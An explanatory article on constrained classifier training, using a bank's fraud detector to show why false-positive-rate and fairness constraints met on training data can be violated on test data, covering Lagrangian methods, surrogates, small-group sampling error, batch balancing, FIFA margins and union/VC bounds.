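# Why classifiers that satisfy a constraint on training data can violate it on test data, and how a held-out split helps

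## Training a classifier under a constraint

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a few classes, for example by labeling a loan application "accept" or "refuse". In machine learning, developers choose a family of models with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer searches for the parameter values that give the lowest total penalty for mistakes on past cases with known answers. A law, a budget or a company policy may also limit how the classifier behaves, for instance how often it refuses people from one group compared with another. Constrained training includes this limit in the search. The resulting classifier satisfies the limit on the past cases, at least approximately, but often violates it on new ones.

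For example, a bank might screen credit applications with a fraud detector. A positive prediction means that the detector flags the application for investigation. The bank wants few errors and considers a missed fraud worse than a false alarm. But an investigation holds up an honest applicant for weeks, so the bank also requires that the detector flag at most 10% of honest applicants. The share of honest applicants that the detector flags is its false positive rate.

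### What the user wants and what the computer solves

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, write the general problem like this:

minimise over θ: E[ℓ₀(x; θ)]

subject to: E[ℓᵢ(x; θ)] ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and x for a case. E is the average over the population, the distribution from which all cases, past and future, are assumed to come. The loss ℓ₀ penalizes mistakes, and each of the m constraints has its own loss ℓᵢ, whose average must not exceed zero. The fraud detector has one constraint, whose loss ℓ₁ is 0.9 for an honest applicant the detector flags, −0.1 for an honest applicant it lets through, and 0 for a fraudster. The average of ℓ₁ is at or below zero exactly when the detector flags at most 10% of honest applicants.

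Nobody can compute these averages, since most of the population has not applied yet. The computer works with a sample of n past cases and replaces each E with an average over them:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ₀(xⱼ; θ)

subject to: (1/n) Σⱼ ℓᵢ(xⱼ; θ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

This version is called constrained empirical risk minimisation. If the sample contains 1,000 honest applicants, the detector may flag at most 100 of them. The violation is the fraction flagged minus the limit of 0.10, so it is +0.03 if the detector flags 130 and −0.01, which is allowed, if it flags 90.

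The computer solves the sample problem, although the user wants a solution to the population problem. Cotter and colleagues argue that a classifier that meets a fairness limit on its training examples may not quite meet it in use. The constraint gap is the violation in the population minus the violation on the data used to enforce the constraint.

### Which goals fit this form

Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, observed that many practical goals can be expressed in terms of p⁺(D), the share of examples in a set D that receive a positive prediction. Each goal then becomes a limit on the shares for chosen sets, and the later literature calls this limit a rate constraint.

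| Goal | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| False positive rate of at most 10% | p⁺(true negatives and false positives together, i.e. all negatives) ≤ 0.10 |
| Recall of at least 95% | p⁺(all positives) ≥ 0.95 |
| Demographic parity | p⁺(group A) = p⁺(group B) |
| Demographic parity relaxed to the 80% rule | p⁺(group B) ≥ 0.8 × p⁺(group A) |
| Equal opportunity | p⁺(positives in A) = p⁺(positives in B) |
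| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity, and also p⁺(negatives in A) = p⁺(negatives in B) |

"Positives" and "negatives" here are cases whose correct label is positive or negative, so recall is the share of real frauds that the detector catches. Changing the sign turns a lower limit into an upper limit, and an equality can be written as two inequalities. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, advise leaving some margin between the two inequalities, which makes the problem easier to solve.

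Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, fits less well because it is a ratio whose denominator changes with the model. One can still rearrange a precision target into a rate constraint, but a model that misses that constraint by 0.01 may miss the precision target by a different amount. Cotter and colleagues also warn that precision's behaviour on new data is harder to analyse.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds to address two flaws in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified people from group A and unqualified people from group B, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. And if the two groups default at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Equalized odds always allows the perfect predictor, because it compares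 people only with others who have the same true outcome. Most of this literature treats a positive prediction as a benefit, such as a loan. For the fraud detector, a positive prediction is a burden, so the requirement of equal false positive rates is the part of equalized odds that protects honest applicants.

The 80% rule comes from US employment practice. Under guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.76, which is below the threshold. Under the same guidelines, a lower ratio may not count as adverse impact when it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, but machine learning papers tend to treat 80% as a hard limit.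 The rule may also be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the rule, has gone to the White House for review.

### Finding the right penalty

The simplest way to discourage false alarms is to add the false positive rate to the loss with some fixed weight. The difficulty is choosing the weight. The bank knows that it wants 10%, but it has no idea whether that corresponds to a weight of 0.3 or 30, and the answer changes with the model and with every other penalty in the sum. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. For the fraud detector the Lagrangian is

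L(θ, λ) = average loss + λ × (false positive rate − 0.10)

where λ, the multiplier, is zero or more. (Dividing by the number of honest applicants, where the sample problem divides by all n, only rescales λ.) The standard way to think about L is as a contest between two parts of the algorithm. A fitting player chooses θ to make L small. A multiplier player chooses λ to make L large.

Suppose the multiplier player moves last. If the model flags 13% of honest applicants, which violates the constraint, this player can make L as large as it likes by raising λ. Its best move against a model that flags 9% is λ = 0, which makes L equal to the average loss. The fitting player therefore does best by choosing the lowest-loss model that meets the constraint, which is the solution to the sample problem.

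In practice the players take turns. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, start λ at zero, fit the model, measure the violation, and move λ in proportion to it:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × violation)

With a step size of 10 and some invented but plausible flagging rates, three rounds look like this:

| Round | λ during fitting | Honest applicants flagged | Violation | New λ |
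| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 18% | +0.08 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 13% | +0.03 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 9% | −0.01 | 1.0 |

In round 1 there is no penalty for false alarms, and the detector flags far too many honest applicants. By round 3, flagging one more percentage point of honest applicants adds as much to the training objective as a 0.011 increase in average loss. This penalty is slightly larger than needed to meet the limit, so the penalty multiplier λ is lowered. If training goes well, λ settles at a value where the detector exactly meets the limit, or at zero if the detector meets the limit without a penalty. If λ keeps growing, usually no model in the family can meet the constraint.

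Refitting a large neural network in every round would take too much computation, so the fitting player usually takes a single small step per round. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared this version with fixed penalties on a small two-class task where the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target. None of the fixed weights did, and the closest one produced a model with 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the Lagrangian method. They concede that a finer search might well find a fixed weight that works. Still, the result supports their practical point that a badly chosen step size mostly slows training, while a badly chosen weight changes the problem being solved.

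### Counts need a smooth stand-in

The fitting player updates the parameters in small steps using the gradient of L, which measures how L would change if each parameter moved by a tiny amount. A false positive rate is a count divided by a constant, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. For example, if the detector flags every score above zero, and a small change in θ shifts an honest applicant's score from −0.40 to −0.39, the count stays the same. The rate's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the fitting player cannot use it to decide how to change θ.

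The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smooth quantity that rises and falls roughly with the rate. A common one is the hinge, which adds max(0, 1 + score) for each honest applicant. Its slope is usable for training, but its total differs from the number of honest applicants flagged. An honest applicant with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6 to the total although the detector does not flag them, and one with a score of 2 adds 3 to the total but only 1 to the count. A detector that flags 8% of honest applicants can still have an average hinge value far above the limit, so training against the hinge alone may reduce accuracy unnecessarily. Other surrogates can underestimate the rate and let the detector exceed the real limit.

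In the *Two-Player Games* paper, Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the fitting player needs a gradient of the constraint. The multiplier player needs only the size of the violation, which a computer can find by counting. They therefore give the surrogate to the fitting player and the true rate to the multiplier player, so the multiplier responds to the limit that the bank actually set. Because the two players no longer optimize the same quantity, the standard theory of such games does not apply, and Cotter and colleagues needed a different update rule for the multipliers to recover a guarantee.

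### When no single model settles the contest

Turn-taking can also fail to converge. Suppose there are only two detectors, and the limit on flagging honest applicants is 10%. Detector A has an average loss of 0.05 and flags 14% of honest applicants, so its Lagrangian is 0.05 + 0.04λ. Detector B has an average loss of 0.10 and flags 4%, so its Lagrangian is 0.10 − 0.06λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.5. When λ is below 0.5, the fitting player picks A, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 0.5, the fitting player picks B, which is under the limit, so λ falls and the algorithm keeps switching between the two detectors forever.

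Mixing the two models avoids this problem. If the bank uses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 for each application, the expected false positive rate is 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 4% = 10%, and the expected loss is 0.07, well below the 0.10 of B alone. A classifier that picks one of several models at random for each prediction is called a stochastic classifier. Real model families contain far more than two models, but the same swinging can occur with neural networks because they are non-convex (their loss surface is not a single bowl). After thousands of rounds, the algorithm produces a mixture of thousands of models, which is impractical to deploy. Cotter and colleagues proved that a mixture of at most m + 1 models does at least as well, where m is the number of constraints. The bank has one constraint, so it needs at most two models.

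The mixture meets the limit only on average, and detector A alone violates it. A bank using the mixture might also flag an application on Monday and pass an identical one on Tuesday, which is awkward. For cases where that is unacceptable, Cotter and colleagues also tested methods that return a single model, without a guarantee. Another option is to damp the multiplier's movements. Ramirez and colleagues did this to reach the correct single solution on a toy non-convex problem where plain turn-taking does not converge and no fixed penalty weight can work.

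### Use with neural networks

Ramirez and colleagues list current applications of this kind of training: sparsity in image classifiers (forcing most of a network's parameters to zero), fairness across 100 sub-groups, and safety thresholds for language models. In their timings, the multiplier updates lengthened a training run by about 5% on one task and under 2% on another.

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared four constrained algorithms with two baselines on US census records from Oklahoma. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the constraint required the average losses for white and non-white people to be close. Because the loss is smooth, they needed no surrogate. Ordinary training broke the constraint. Two algorithms related to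 the Lagrangian method gave the best compromise. On test data, one of them cut a measure of departure from equalized odds from 0.155 to 0.108 but raised the error rate from 20.9% to 22.3%. These are averages over ten runs that varied a fair amount, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact size. Kliachkin and colleagues also report that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to converge on problems as general as theirs. In a second experiment, with five groups by marital status, a fixed-penalty baseline met every constraint on the training data but eventually broke the one for divorced people on the test data.

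### Three roles for data

To see a failure like that one, developers need data that played no part in fitting the model. They usually divide their cases at random into three sets. They fit the parameters only on the training set. They use the held-out set, which many papers call the validation set, to enforce, correct or check constraints. They use the test set for the final measurement and base no decisions about the model on it. Kliachkin and colleagues split their 17,917 records into 14,333 for training, 1,792 held out and 1,792 for testing, and used the held-out records to choose the algorithms' settings. The multiplier player in the fraud example counted false alarms on the training set, but its update rule also allows it to count them on held-out data.

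A test set stops being an independent check once people use its results to make decisions. Goh and colleagues describe a team that compares each new candidate with its current model on the same test set and deploys the winner. Each decision fits the deployed model slightly more closely to those test cases, until the test set works like a second training set. Goh and colleagues recommend drawing a fresh test sample for each comparison and labelling only the cases where the two models disagree, which reduces the labelling work.

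## Why a constraint met on a sample can fail in the population

Suppose the fraud detector flags exactly 100 of the 1,000 honest applicants in its training set, so it meets the 10% limit with nothing to spare. In the population it flags 11.8%. Its violation is 0 on the training data and +0.018 in the population, and the constraint gap is the second number minus the first:

constraint gap = (population rate − 0.10) − (sample rate − 0.10) = population rate − sample rate

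The limit cancels, so the gap is simply the difference between two false positive rates. For a lower limit, such as a recall of at least 95%, the violation is the limit minus the rate, and the gap is the sample recall minus the population recall. Either way, a positive gap means that the classifier does worse in the population than on the data used to enforce the constraint. Moving one term across gives a more practical version:

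population violation = sample violation + constraint gap

The bank can calculate the sample violation exactly but can only estimate the population violation, normally from a test set, and that estimate has its own error.

### Other reasons for a violation on test data

Sometimes a model violates a constraint on test data because the optimiser failed to satisfy it even on the training data. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter and colleagues trained models to recognise search queries that call for a map. In each of ten regions, the new model had to be at least as accurate as the one already in use. With one algorithm, the largest violation over the ten regions was 0.0194 on the training data and 0.0210 on the test data. With another, it was −0.0003 on the training data, meaning that all ten constraints were met, and 0.0176 on the test data. The test violations are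 similar, but the first model's was mostly present in training and grew by only 0.0016, while the second model's appeared only on the test data, after a rise of 0.0179. More data might help the second model but would do little for the first.

Surrogate error can also be mistaken for a constraint gap. If the average surrogate value on the training data is 0.10 but the detector flags 13% of honest applicants there, it will probably flag about 13% in the population too. The constraint gap is then close to zero, and the difference between 10% and 13% comes from the surrogate. To measure the gap, developers have to count actual flags for both the training rate and the population rate.

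The definition also assumes that past and future cases come from the same population. Suppose the bank starts advertising to students, whose honest applications look different from those of earlier applicants. The detector's false positive rate may jump, but a held-out test set of old applications will still show 10%.

Finally, a model can violate a constraint on new data without losing any accuracy there. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers (ResNet-10) on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The difference between training and test data was more than ten times larger for equalized odds than for the error rate. One reason is that the error rate averages over everyone, whereas a fairness constraint compares averages over much smaller groups.

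### Sampling error in a single classifier

It helps to start with a detector that nobody fitted to the sample, for instance one that the bank bought ready-made. Say its true false positive rate is exactly 10%, and the bank checks it on 400 honest applicants. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. The bank expects 40 flags but will often see 35 or 46. About 46% of such samples contain more than 40 flags and so show a violation, although the detector meets its limit. With 40,000 honest applicants the standard error falls to 0.15 points, but close to half of all samples would still show a violation, because the detector sits exactly on the limit. The violations would just be very small.

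The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A detector with a true rate of 13% will have a measured rate of 10% or less in about 4% of samples of 400 honest applicants, and in about 23% of samples of 100.

For a fixed classifier, the sample rate is too high about as often as it is too low, so these errors cancel on average and the expected constraint gap is zero. This no longer holds when the classifier is trained on the sample.

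### Optimisation moves the classifier to the limit

A detector that flags more applications catches more fraud, so the constrained detector with the lowest loss will usually flag the full 10% of honest applicants that the constraint allows. It will flag fewer only if the best unconstrained detector also flags fewer than 10% of them.

If the limit is 10%, a detector with a sample rate of 6% would still meet it with a population rate 3 points higher, but a detector with a sample rate of exactly 10% violates it if its population rate is any higher.

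Cotter and colleagues report several models of this kind. One of their algorithms finishes by choosing the best mixture of a few models on the training data, and this step tends to put the mixture exactly on the limit. In five of their tasks, the largest violation on the training data was 0.0000. The same mixtures did less well on test data:

| Task | Constraint | Training examples | Largest test violation |
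| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who will sign up for a bank product | Positive rate of each of five age groups at most 2 points above the overall rate | 31,647 | −0.0024 |
| Who earns over $50,000 (Adult) | Recall for each of four groups at least 95% of overall recall | 34,189 | +0.0059 |
| Who will reoffend (COMPAS) | Recall for each of four groups at most 5 points above overall recall | 4,320 | +0.0147 |
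| Do two listings describe the same business | Recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries, and three further limits | 11,560 | +0.0752 |
| Which search results to discard | At most 5% of the old model's correct decisions lost in each of ten regions | 1,282,532 | +0.0065 |

Four of the five violations are positive. The two largest come from the two smallest training sets.

Training also tends to select detectors that happen to flag a smaller share of honest applicants in the sample than in the population. For example, two detectors might both have a true rate of 11%, but in the training sample one flags 9.8% of honest applicants and the other 12.1%. Only the first meets the constraint, so training can return only that one. On average, a detector selected this way has a true rate above its sample rate, even though the expected gap between the two rates is zero for either detector taken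 alone.

### The worst of many constraints

Most of the tasks in the table have several constraints, and a classifier fails if it violates any one of them. Suppose the bank operates in ten regions and requires a false positive rate of at most 10% in each. If the true rate is exactly 10% everywhere and the bank checks 400 honest applicants per region, each region has a 54% chance of showing no violation. The chance that all ten show none is 0.54¹⁰, or about 0.2%. On average, the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 12.3%.

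Keeping the true rate somewhat below the limit helps less than one might expect. If the true rate is 8% in every region, each region's measured rate has only about a 6% chance of exceeding the limit on a test set, but nearly half of test sets will contain at least one region whose measured rate does.

These figures assume that the regions do not overlap. Constraints for men, women, Black people and white people share many of the same cases, so their errors are correlated and the largest error is smaller.

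When training puts all ten regions exactly at the 10% limit in the sample, each region's true rate still differs from 10% by the gap between its sample and population rates. At least one region will therefore almost certainly exceed the limit in the population. A test set adds its own noise, so the largest violation measured on it tends to overstate the largest true violation.

### Small groups

How well a constraint will hold in the population depends more on the number of cases used to calculate each rate than on the size of the whole dataset. Suppose the bank has 20,000 applications, a tenth of them from group B, and 2% of each group's applications are fraudulent. Group B then has 1,960 honest applicants, enough to measure a false positive rate of 10% with a standard error of 0.7 points. But it has only 40 fraudsters, and a requirement of equal recall across groups would depend on how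 many of them the detector catches. If it catches 80%, the standard error of that recall is 6.3 points.

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) worked out what a finite sample can guarantee for equalized odds. They first showed that exact equality is the wrong requirement. If a sample has two honest applicants from group A and three from group B, the detector's false positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 for A and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for B. The two rates match only if the detector flags all five applicants or none of them. If the numbers of fraudsters are similarly awkward, the only detectors that satisfy equalized odds on the sample are perfect ones and useless ones that give everyone the same answer. The rates can match more easily in a larger sample, but a detector with equal rates on the sample almost certainly has slightly unequal rates in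 the population.

Woodworth and colleagues therefore let the rates differ by up to a tolerance α. They apply it separately to each true label, so the detector's rate for honest applicants in A must be within α of its rate for honest applicants in B, and likewise for fraudsters. If they applied the tolerance to shares of the whole population instead, a detector could treat a tiny group arbitrarily badly, because the group would hardly affect the total.

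They then proved that, for a fixed classifier and a large enough sample, the largest difference on the sample is within

2 × √(log(16/δ) / (n × P))

of the largest difference in the population, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the sample size and P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label, so n × P is the expected number of such people in the sample. For an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 9,200 people in the rarest combination. If that combination makes up 1% of the population, the bank needs about 920,000 applications. The constants are pessimistic. By the ordinary standard error, about 140 people are enough to pin down a single rate near 10% to within 5 points. But both calculations depend on the count in the rarest combination, and Woodworth and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this. They see it as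 a reason to collect more data on minorities.

The Adult task shows what can go wrong. The constraint for Black people rested on 345 high earners in the training set, 42 in the held-out set and 179 in the test set. The algorithm for which Cotter and colleagues have a theoretical guarantee gave these results:

| | Training violation | Held-out violation | Test violation | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
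| No constraint | 0.0803 | 0.0604 | 0.0555 | 14.28% |
| Constrained | 0.0176 | 0.0023 | 0.0559 | 14.32% |

The constraint seemed to work on the training and held-out sets, which the developers could look at, but it made no improvement on the test set. Ordinary overfitting is not a good explanation, because the model was linear, with 123 parameters, and its error rate was practically the same on training and test data. The cause may be noise. If recall for this group is around 60%, its standard error is 2.6 points on the training set, 3.7 on the test set and 7.6 on the held-out set, where recall is computed from only 42 people and each person changes it by 2.4 points. Errors of this size could easily produce the 3.8-point gap between training and test data. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the constraint failed in the population, though it does show that the held-out set was too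 small to check it.

Of the seven tasks in that paper, the constraints generalised worst on the business listings, where some of the 16 countries had very little data. With the algorithms that count true rates, the largest violation was between 0 and 0.095 on the training data and between 0.075 and 0.19 on the test data. Models trained with the hinge surrogate alone satisfied the constraints better on the test data, because the hinge's overestimates left some of them with an unintended safety margin. One had a violation of −0.0258 on the training data and −0.0082 on the test data. But its test error rate was 34%, more than twice the unconstrained model's 15%.

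More recent theory also points to group size. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) has a theorem on when a demographic parity gap measured on training data carries over to the population. The theorem requires that the model not depend too heavily on the particular sample and that no group's share of the population shrink towards zero.

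### Measured disparities are too large on average

Fairness constraints often limit the absolute difference between two groups' rates, which small samples overstate on average. Suppose the detector truly flags 10% of honest applicants in both groups, and the bank checks 100 from each. The measured rates might be 8% and 13%, or 12% and 9%. Over many such samples, positive and negative differences would cancel, but taking absolute values removes the signs, so the measured disparity averages about 3.4 percentage points even though the true disparity is zero. With 10,000 honest applicants per group, the average is about 0.3 points.

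*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six summaries of disparity across groups, including the difference between the best and worst groups and the average distance from the mean. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer who compares disparities by age with disparities by language could therefore conclude that language is the bigger problem only because there are more languages than age bands.

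For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues give the error exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates

If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 groups, and the sample includes 50 people from each group, the true variance between groups is zero. The second term is still 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. Developers can estimate this term and subtract it from the observed variance.

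The bootstrap, a common method for computing confidence intervals, redraws people at random from the sample many times and recalculates the result each time. Each redraw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the sample, so the correction has to cover both. In the example with 100 equal groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in none of 1,000 simulated datasets. Intervals corrected for both sources of noise contained it in 99.7% of the datasets.

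Lum and colleagues also applied the correction to a model trained on the Adult data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that recall differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, which is too little data to establish a disparity or rule one out. But a team that trusted the uncorrected intervals might impose an unnecessary constraint and reduce accuracy for everyone.

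The same effect can create a constraint gap even when a detector has no disparity in the population. Suppose the bank has 10,000 honest applicants per group in its training set and 100 per group in its test set. Such a detector, if fixed in advance, will show a disparity of about 0.3 points on the training set and 3.4 points on the test set, on average. The gap of about 3 points comes entirely from the different sizes of the two sets.

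### How the gap changes with the amount of data

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by comparing training and test sets of equal size. They used COMPAS, which contains US criminal records, and Adult, with either gender or race as the sensitive attribute. For each training set size n, they drew 21 samples of 2n records and randomly split each into equal training and test halves in 50 different ways, so each point in their graphs summarises 1,050 training runs. Any upward error in the measured disparity affects both halves alike, so the remaining difference comes from the fitting.

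They trained neural networks in the ordinary way and with several methods that add a fairness penalty to the loss. DiffDP penalises the difference between the two groups' average predictions. The other methods for demographic parity penalise statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. On COMPAS, with gender as the attribute, all the methods, including ordinary training, produced a gap, which was most noticeable when there was little training data. Compared with ordinary training, some fairness methods narrowed the gap slightly, while others widened it, in certain cases to double the size.

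A fairness method can make fairness generalise worse, probably because the penalty acts on the disparity in the training sample, part of which is accidental. The model can lower the penalty by fitting that accidental part, whereas training without the penalty doesn't particularly favour doing so. A model with a larger gap between training and test disparity can still be fairer on test data. If one model's disparity rises from 0.01 in training to 0.03 on test data, and another's rises from 0.15 to 0.16, the first has twice the gap but is still much fairer.

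Laakom and colleagues also derived bounds on the gap, one of which is smallest when the groups are equally large. This suggested a simple change. Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, and batch balancing draws half of each batch from each group. On COMPAS, the disparity on test data changed as follows:

| Method and attribute | Training examples | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
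| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffDP, gender | 250 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| DiffDP, gender | 2,500 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| DiffDP, race | 2,500 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| HSIC (a dependence penalty), gender | 2,500 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover (another one), gender | 2,500 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing reduces test disparity a lot for some methods and only slightly for others. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the attribute and 20,000 examples, it cut DiffDP's test disparity from 0.038 to 0.020.

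It is less clear why balancing works. It doesn't add people to the smaller group, so the group sizes in the bound stay the same. The gap between training and test violations is widest when data are scarce, yet for DiffDP on COMPAS, balancing removed a quarter of the disparity at 250 examples and almost nine tenths at 2,500. Perhaps balanced batches mainly give the penalty a steadier estimate of the disparity, so that training enforces the constraint better. Much of the benefit would then come from a lower training violation and only some of it from a smaller gap.

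### Wider margins for small groups

Balancing changes how often members of a small group appear in training. FIFA, a method from Deng and colleagues, instead changes how confidently the model must classify them. A classifier's margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is small, a slightly different example may fall on the wrong side of the boundary. A small group's training examples are a poor guide to where its other members lie, so FIFA pushes the boundary further away from small groups.

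During training, FIFA subtracts an amount Δ from the score of the correct class before calculating the loss, so the model has to be right by a wider margin to achieve the same loss. For an example from class i and group a,

Δ = C / ñᵢ^(1/4) + δ

where ñᵢ is the size of the class, adjusted for the sizes of the groups within it, and C is a constant that developers tune. Because of the fourth root, a class with a sixteenth of the adjusted size gets twice the margin from the first term. The extra amount δ is zero for the largest group in each class, and developers tune it for the others. The method needs to know people's groups only during training.

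Deng and colleagues tested FIFA on CelebA with ResNet-18, a somewhat larger network. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the constraint was equalized odds between men and women. They trained the network under three tolerances, with the ordinary loss and with FIFA's, and added up the differences between men and women for the two labels:

| Tolerance | Ordinary loss, training | Ordinary loss, test | FIFA, training | FIFA, test |
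| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.69% | 20.29% | 5.31% | 2.75% |
| 5% | 9.45% | 17.92% | 2.63% | 3.29% |
| 10% | 11.37% | 26.15% | 3.11% | 2.65% |

With the ordinary loss, the difference between men and women roughly doubled or tripled from training to test data. With FIFA it stayed small, and in two of the three rows it was lower on the test data than on the training data. At the 1% tolerance, though, the ordinary model was already well over the limit on its training data, so not all of its 20.29% is a constraint gap. A more serious problem with the comparison is that Deng and colleagues chose each method's settings by their results on the test set. FIFA has more settings to tune than the ordinary loss, so it had more chances to benefit from luck, and its advantage on new photographs is probably somewhat smaller than in the table.

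Logistic regression, a much simpler model, had almost no gap between training and test data on Adult. At the 1% tolerance, the ordinary loss gave a difference of 6.79% in training and 6.75% on test data. The simple model missed the limit in training by as much as the neural network did, but the network's gap was 13.6 points.

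## How model capacity widens the gap

The neural network with the 13.6-point gap and the logistic regression with almost none were trained on different datasets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of capacity (how many different labellings of the data a class of models can produce). But there is a statistical reason to expect capacity to matter, which a small example can illustrate.

### Why the chosen model looks better than it is

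As with the two detectors that shared a true rate of 11%, training tends to select models that were lucky on the sample, so the chosen model's measured rate is too low on average. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), a paper on constraints that must hold for individual inputs, also attributes this to using the same sample to select the predictor and to measure it.

Suppose the bank has 200 candidate detectors. Each truly flags 12% of honest applicants, and their errors are independent. The bank checks all of them on the same 400 honest applicants, so a candidate appears to comply if it flags at most 40. Each candidate flags 48 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5, and has about a 12% chance of flagging 40 or fewer. About 25 of the 200 therefore appear to comply, and the bank deploys the one that catches the most fraud. Its measured rate will be around 9.4%, but its true rate is still 12%.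 Because its low measured rate was due to chance, it has about a one in eight chance of passing on 400 new honest applicants, like any other candidate.

With only one candidate, the check would probably have worked, since a detector with a true rate of 12% fails it 88% of the time. The chance that at least one such detector passes is 48% with five candidates, 73% with ten and 93% with twenty. With a longer list, even worse detectors can pass. A detector with a true rate of 15% passes about once in 465 tries, so probably none would pass in a list of 200, but about 21 would in a list of 10,000.

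Even if the list includes some detectors that truly comply, as a real one might, the bank can still pick one that doesn't. Suppose 100 candidates have a true rate of 8% and another 100 have a true rate of 12%. About 94 of the first group and 12 of the second appear to comply. If the bank picked at random from these 106, it would usually get one that truly complies. But it picks the one that catches the most fraud, and detectors that flag more people generally catch more fraud, so it tends to pick one of the 12 that appear to comply only by chance.

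The number of candidate classifiers can overstate this effect because real candidates are not independent. Two networks with nearly equal parameters flag nearly the same applicants, so if one meets the constraint on the training data by luck, the other probably does too. A million such networks may offer no more chances for luck than a few dozen independent ones. The bias disappears if the constraint doesn't affect which classifier is chosen, for instance because the most accurate detector flags only 3% of honest applicants anyway.

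### A bound for a finite list

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For one detector chosen in advance and n honest applicants,

P(true rate − measured rate ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

After selection this no longer applies to the chosen detector. The way around the problem is to cover every detector on the list at once. The chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

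P(at least one of N detectors has true rate − measured rate ≥ t) ≤ N × exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √((log N + log(1/δ)) / (2n))

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every detector's true rate is less than t above its measured rate, and this includes whichever detector the bank picks. For 400 honest applicants and 95% confidence, t is 6.1 percentage points for one fixed detector and 10.2 points for 200. The derivation doesn't assume independent candidates, but someone has to fix the list before looking at the sample.

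The margin grows slowly because it depends on N only through its logarithm. With a million detectors, it is 14.5 points. With 40,000 honest applicants, the three margins shrink to 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 points. Extra constraints increase the margin in the same way as extra models. If the bank has ten regions with 400 honest applicants in each, and 200 candidate models, the union bound has to cover 2,000 combinations of region and model, and the margin rises from 10.2 to 11.5 points.

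The bound is too loose to be useful for neural networks, even though it depends only on the logarithm of the number of possible models. A network with a million 16-bit parameters can take 2 to the power of 16 million different forms, so the formula requires about 55 billion honest applicants to bring the margin down to one percentage point. Networks trained on ordinary datasets do far better than the bound predicts, so the number of possible models is a poor measure of their capacity.

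### Classes with infinitely many models

In theoretical work, parameters are usually continuous, which makes N infinite. But on any set of applicants, many parameter values flag the same people, so it is enough to count the different patterns of flags. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of cases on which a class can produce every possible pattern. The class of linear detectors with 20 features has a VC dimension of 21. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d patterns on m cases, where m is at least d and e is about 2.718.

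The proof that this is enough compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so for 400 honest applicants, m is 800. The linear detector can produce at most about 10⁴² of the 10²⁴¹ possible patterns. The natural logarithm of that count is about 97, compared with 5.3 for the list of 200, and a sample of 400 is far too small for it. But d stays the same as the sample grows, so the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n).

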